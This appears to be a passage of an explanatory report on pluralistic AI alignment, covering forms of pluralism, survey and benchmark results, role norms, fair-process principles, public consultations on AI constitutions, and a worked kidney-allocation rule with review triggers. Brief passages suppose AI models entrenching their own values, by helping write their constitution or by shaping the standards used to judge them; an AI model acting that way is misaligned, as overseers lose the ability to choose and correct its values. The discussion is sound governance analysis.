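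| Form | What the model does | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | The case for a ban, for a partial ban and against any ban |
| Steerable | Takes the viewpoint it is told to take | The case for a ban, if they ask for the view of a teacher who wants one |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | "Yes" about 60% of the time and "no" otherwise |

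Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some, though not conclusive, evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody still has to decide where the window ends, and if it is too wide, the model will give weak positions the same standing as strong ones. The window also moves over time, so a model built this way in 1972 might have presented a ban on interracial marriage as a reasonable view because so many Americans still supported one.

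Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the viewpoint, so the developer only has to decide which viewpoints to exclude. It fails when the model caricatures a viewpoint, for instance when it answers as an elderly farmer but few elderly farmers would recognise their own views in the answer. Distributional pluralism is useful to researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it is less suitable for giving advice because the answer would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

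### How well models do each

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many viewpoints a model's replies cover. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,208 Americans on 60 topics and identified viewpoints from the statements people agreed and disagreed with. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people who held it felt the reply represented them. The eight models covered only 35–41% of viewpoints on average, and their combined replies covered 69%. The models mostly did better on popular viewpoints than on rare ones.

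A reply can leave out some viewpoints and still satisfy people who disagree. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to give their own position on four of 20 divisive issues and rate one AI reply about each. They collected default replies from five models and had GPT 5.4 argue for each side and write a balanced reply, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the tradeoffs. The table shows average approval on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

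| Reply | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval of a balanced reply was only about 0.06 points lower than its approval of a reply that agreed with it. On abortion, however, the drop among conservatives was 26%, which Stray and colleagues attribute to people disapproving of any reply that included the other side. One opponent of school vouchers complained that there were no other perspectives to consider because the other side was simply wrong.

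According to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief. An assistant that remembers its user's politics might therefore present less of the disagreement on an issue than one that knows nothing about them.

Whether a model can take a requested viewpoint depends on its training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, trained versions of three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. All three could argue either side well at first, but as training went on they increasingly failed to take the other side when told to, even on topics absent from training. A small share of the failures were refusals, but usually the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training them only to recognise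 matching answers restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved their default opinions. Developers usually train on many aims at once, so commercial assistants may lose less.

Even a small majority can create this kind of one-sided pressure. Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer a to answer b, so the fitted lead of a is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. By the formula for the best trained model under RLHF, a model that started out giving each answer half the time will now give a with probability σ(0.20/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. With τ at 1, that probability is 55%, which matches the population. It rises as the penalty weakens, to 88% with τ at 0.1 and 98% with τ at 0.05. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that avoids this exaggeration of the majority view by requiring the developer to choose how often each perspective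 should appear.

Models do poorly at matching a population's survey answers unless developers train them to. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that each model's answers to a security survey hardly varied from run to run, and that different models answered similarly, but the proportions giving each answer didn't match those among humans. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that general-purpose models don't reliably reproduce survey results, especially for under-represented groups. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that training models on survey data helped and that the trained models could also match people's answers to new questions in the same field, but they sometimes got worse at unrelated tasks, such as creative ones.

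A model can match the whole population perfectly and still make large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

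### Where personalisation fails

If an assistant could learn each user's values, every user could have their own target and nobody would have to agree. That works for replies that affect only the reader, but not for decisions that bind several people.

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients. Ana has waited six years and would gain eight years of life, while Ben has waited two years and would gain 14. The hospital scores patients like this:

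score = years waited + w × years gained

Ana gets 6 + 8w and Ben gets 2 + 14w, so Ben comes first if w is above 2/3. Ana's personal assistant could set w at 0.5 and Ben's could set it at 1, and each would explain convincingly why its user should get the kidney. The hospital would still need a single w. If it let each surgeon use a personalised system, the result would depend on which surgeon was on duty.

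The three forms of pluralism don't settle the matter either. A model could present the case for each patient, argue for whichever one the hospital named, or recommend Ben with a probability equal to his public support. The last option amounts to a lottery, which some people would think fair, but the hospital would first have to decide to hold one. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar distinction in their survey of the field. They treat personalisation as a separate aim because predicting what each person wants doesn't show that a system represents a population's disagreements.

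### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, as an alternative to combining preferences, developers should align a system with norms for its social role, such as tutor or general assistant. In their view, the people with a stake in that role should negotiate the norms.

Teachers, parents, pupils and the education ministry in Indonesia may disagree about religion and politics but agree that the AI assistant for schoolteachers should mark all pupils by the same standard, admit when it is unsure and not do pupils' homework. They don't need to agree on the reasons. A parent may object to the assistant doing homework because cheating is dishonest, and a teacher may object because the pupil learns nothing.

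Norms for a role probably change more slowly than opinions about individual answers, but they do change. Donald Oken found in 1961 that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed in Chicago preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When other researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% of the doctors who responded preferred to tell them. An AI medical assistant aligned with the 1961 understanding of a doctor's role would have been badly out of date by 1979.

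Some roles have no established norms to start from. People have centuries of experience with teachers and doctors, but not with artificial companions. Negotiation also favours those who can walk away. An education ministry can cancel its contract with the developer, but a pupil can't choose another school system. An agreement between the ministry and the pupil could therefore reflect the ministry's power more than the pupil's interests.

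### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose aligning AI systems with principles that result from a fair process, so that the target can be justified to people who hold different values. They think it isn't enough for a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because those standards give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't provide a justification to everyone the system affects.

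A fair process differs from a survey because people can respond to one another's claims. Suppose a patient has a rare tissue type, so suitable kidneys seldom become available. She would be one respondent among thousands in a survey, but in a fair process she could point out that a rule based only on waiting time and years of life gained would leave her with almost no chance, and the others would have to answer her or change the rule.

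The proposal also changes the moving-target argument. If the target is a set of principles adopted through a process, it changes only when the process adopts new ones. A change in public opinion doesn't by itself make the system misaligned, though it can be a reason to reopen the process. If nobody ever reopened the process, the principles would gradually lose the justification that made them the target.

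### What AI companies have tried

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on proposed statements and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with wide support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well on language and maths. Anthropic later used one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, in training its Claude 3 models.

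OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company then surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, asking them to rank possible replies to contested requests, and compared their views with the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the Model Spec and that the company adopted some changes where they disagreed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agreement was 80%, participants came originally from more than 50 countries, and OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content.

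A thousand people from 50 countries is an average of 20 per country, which is too few to represent many countries separately. With a sample of 20, the margin of error for a share of 50% is about 22 points. The 80% figure could also hide a group that often disagrees with the document. If nine tenths of participants agreed with it 85% of the time and the rest only 35%, the average would still be 80%. Outsiders can look for such groups because OpenAI made the data public, as the Longterm Wiki notes.

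Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the 2023 version was a set of instructions that Claude struggled to apply to new situations. The new version relies more on explaining principles but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic uses the new version to create training data and to rank Claude's responses.

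*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, which at least makes public that AI systems helped write the target for later systems. If those models suggested changes that suited their existing values, though, those values could persist without anyone having chosen to keep them.

Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document", according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, and Askell and colleagues say they intend to revise it as their understanding improves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts. These promises to keep learning don't give the public a date for the next review or a way to demand one.

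People need to understand an AI's principles to contest them. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor objects that Anthropic assumes without explanation that the public won't want to study the constitution's details. He argues that if the company thought the text too difficult for most people, it should have produced a version they could follow.

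In all these exercises, the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The people affected could not hold the company to the result, so these were consultations and fell short of a fair process.

### A rule for allocating kidneys

Suppose a national transplant agency wants an AI system to rank patients for each available kidney, using the formula above. The agency needs a w that people with different values can accept, and a way to change it later.

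The agency could start by asking patients, donors' families, doctors and the general public in a survey how they would set w. Patients know most about what waiting is like, but each has an interest in a rule that favours people like them. The agency could therefore leave the decision to a randomly selected panel of citizens, who would hear from every group first. It should also interview extra people from small groups, because if 2% of patients have a rare tissue type, a survey of 1,000 patients will include only about 20 of them.

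Some principles should be outside the panel's control. The agency could rule that race, religion, wealth and supposed value to society never affect priority, that the same rule applies to everyone, and that patients can see the reasons for their ranking and appeal against it. Such protections would guard against decisions like those of a Seattle committee in the 1960s, which considered matters such as patients' income and church activities when deciding who would receive scarce dialysis treatment. Under the agency's principles, the system would also ignore patients' past violent crimes, which the kidney experiments included, even if most people wanted them to count. These principles could be changed, but only through a harder procedure, such as an act of parliament.

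Say the panel sets w at 0.6. Ana then scores 10.8 and Ben 10.4, so Ana gets the kidney. The agency publishes the rule with a version number, the date it takes effect and an expiry date four years later. It records which version produced each decision, so that anyone investigating a complaint can apply the rule that was in force at the time. If the panel hasn't agreed on a new version by the expiry date, the old one continues for six months while doctors check every recommendation. When a new version takes effect, patients keep credit for the years they have already waited.

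The agency should also list in advance what will start an early review.

| What has changed | Evidence that starts a review | What the review can change |
|---|---|---|
| Medical facts | New treatments or tests alter how long patients are likely to live | The estimates of years gained |
| Results | One group waits much longer than its medical condition explains | Whatever part of the rule causes the gap |
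| Public opinion | Two surveys in a row show a shift larger than their margin of error | w |

Opinion surveys would miss some serious errors. American hospitals used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood test, which delayed many of them in qualifying for the transplant waiting list. The national transplant network banned race-based calculations in 2022, and then had hospitals credit affected patients for the waiting time they had lost. The correction came from evidence about the formula and didn't depend on any change in what people valued.

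For opinion, the threshold has to be high enough to exclude noise, since people often contradict themselves on this kind of choice. If each survey's estimate of w has a margin of error of 0.08, the margin for the difference between two surveys is about 0.11. A new estimate of 0.70 would then be too close to 0.60 to start a review, although it would put Ben ahead of Ana. An estimate of 0.75 would be enough if a second survey confirmed that it wasn't a temporary reaction, such as one to a news story about one patient.

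### Checking the rule's own influence

People may come to favour a rule because they have got used to it. To measure this, the agency could introduce the system in some regions a year before others and survey people in both. Suppose the average w that people favour rises from 0.60 to 0.72 where the system is in use and from 0.60 to 0.64 elsewhere. The estimated influence is:

(0.72 − 0.60) − (0.64 − 0.60) = 0.08

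Two thirds of the rise would then be due to the system. The panel shouldn't automatically ignore that part, because people may have learned something by watching the rule work. It should ask them for their reasons, and be more cautious if they mainly say that this is how things are done. Once every region uses the system, the agency can no longer make this comparison and would have to rely on weaker ones, such as a comparison with a neighbouring country. It could also have doctors record their own ranking in a sample of cases before they see the system's.

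The rule can also distort the medical data. Großmann describes a feedback loop in predictive policing, where sending more police to an area leads them to observe more crime there, which seems to justify sending still more. If the system underestimates how many years patients over 70 would gain, few of them will receive kidneys, so there will be few records that could correct the estimate. The agency could use records from countries with different rules, or check its estimates against cases where an older patient received a kidney that no younger patient could use.

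The system can help the panel by calculating how many patients each value of w would favour. It shouldn't choose the survey questions or be the panel's only source of arguments, because it could then influence the standard people use to judge it.

### What changes for assistants and content moderation

A personal assistant needs far less public agreement. Alice can decide for herself whether hers should refuse to order fast food, and change that instruction without consulting a panel. Other people need a say only in what the assistant may do to them. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. A norm for the assistant's role could allow it to help her keep the information confidential but forbid it from lying to the client.

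The same example shows why an assistant should be slow to revise its view of a user's values. The employee has compromised for a few weeks but may care about honesty as much as ever, so an assistant that treated her latest choices as her new values could wrongly conclude that she cares less. It could instead keep a dated list of what it believes she values, show it to her every few months and ask what has changed. That would also give her a chance to notice changes that the assistant had encouraged.

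Content moderation, in which a social media platform decides which posts to remove, falls between the other two cases. Tzeng and Dignum mention a sarcastic meme that one user finds funny and another finds offensive. The platform can leave much of that to filters that let each user choose what they see. But a filter doesn't protect a woman whose home address other users are sharing, because the danger comes from other people seeing it. The platform needs a common rule for this kind of harm, and it should consult both frequent targets of abuse and people whose posts it often removes.

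Review also has to be faster than for kidneys, because new insults can spread within weeks. The platform could let its staff update the list of examples every week but reserve changes to the underlying principles for a yearly review with outside members. Publishing detailed rules helps honest users understand decisions but also helps abusers avoid detection. The policy's influence on users is also hard to measure. When a platform removes a type of post, users see less of it and may come to find it more shocking, so a later survey of users would partly measure the policy's effect. Surveying people who don't use the platform would give a rough comparison.

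### Who chooses the process

Großmann's main objection applies to all of these designs. If people disagree about w, they can also disagree about whether a citizens' panel or a committee of doctors should set it. A second process could choose between the two, but people could dispute that process too, and so on without end. He accepts that Gabriel and Keeling's approach is more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but thinks it doesn't solve the problem.

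People often agree on how to make a decision even when they disagree about what it should be. Most voters, for example, accept governments they voted against. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that something similar is possible with AI, because people on opposite sides of an issue mostly approved of the same balanced reply. However, the results on abortion show that this agreement can be weakest on the issues people care about most.

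Many decisions are also the same whichever process a developer chooses. Suppose patients would set w at 0.5, the panel at 0.6 and doctors at 0.8. Ana gets the kidney under the first two values and Ben under the third, so it matters who decides. But if the choice is between Ana and Carl, who has waited one year and would gain nine, Carl's score is 1 + 9w. Ana beats him at any w below 5, so all three groups would choose her. The agency could run past cases through each group's rule and count how often the results differ. If they differed in 3% of cases, the choice of process would affect 3% of kidneys. That could still be a matter of life and death for those patients, but it wouldn't make the whole target arbitrary.

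For the remaining cases, the agency has to start from existing institutions, such as a parliament. These usually exclude children and people not yet born, some of whom will one day need kidneys under the rule. Starting there is defensible if the process can correct itself, for instance by adding members to speak for excluded groups. Großmann is right that this doesn't produce a uniquely correct target. But a system can still conform to a published rule that came from one of several acceptable processes, and people can check whether it does. He agrees that developers can build useful systems despite conflicting objectives, as long as they recognise that managing the conflicts means continuing to make value judgments.

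### Capture

Organised groups can try to manipulate a procedure that allows revision. Großmann warns that AI makes it easy to submit more comments and applications than institutions can handle. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a proposed change to the kidney rule and 60% support it. If an opponent adds 500 machine-written comments under invented names, support appears to fall to 40%.

Random selection makes this much harder. If an organised group has 10,000 members in a country of 10 million adults, a random panel of 1,000 would include one member on average. The protection weakens if most people decline. If every member of the group accepts an invitation but only 5% of other people do, the group would get about 20 places on average. That is still only 2% of the panel, but it could be enough to influence a close vote or dominate some discussions. Paying participants and giving them time off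 work would raise the acceptance rate.

The organisers can also capture a process by asking convenient questions or adopting only the answers they like. A company that consults the public about its own products has an obvious motive to do so. It could reduce suspicion by letting an outside body write the questions, publishing all the answers, and giving written reasons for each proposal it rejects, but only a contract, a regulator or a law could force it to follow the result.

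Making revision harder protects against capture, but it can also cause lock-in. If a change needs 80% support, a captured majority of 60% can't pass one, but any group with just over 20% of the votes can block the correction of a mistake. A high threshold therefore makes sense for removing protections, such as the ban on considering race, and a lower one for adjusting numbers such as w.

### The cost of frequent revision

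Patients plan their lives around their chances of getting a kidney, and doctors have to learn each new version of the rule. If the agency changed w after every survey, Ana could move to the top of the list one year and down again the next, even if nothing about her had changed. Waiting longer between revisions avoids this, but the rule will fit people's values less well in the meantime.

A simple model shows the tradeoff. Suppose each revision costs c, in disruption and expense, and a rule that is t years old does harm at a rate of d × t per year because it is out of date. If the agency revises every k years, the average yearly cost is:

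c/k + dk/2

This is lowest when k = √(2c/d). With c = 8 and d = 1, the best interval is four years, which gives a total of 4 per year. Revising every year would give 8.5, and every ten years would give 5.8. If values changed four times as fast, the best interval would halve to two years.

Nobody can measure c and d exactly, but because of the square root, an agency that misjudges the speed of change by a factor of four misjudges the interval only by a factor of two. Subjects on which opinion moves slowly need fewer revisions than contested ones, so a single timetable for every part of a long document such as the Model Spec would be wasteful. The agency can also lower c by giving notice of changes and letting patients keep the credit they have earned, which makes more frequent revisions practical.
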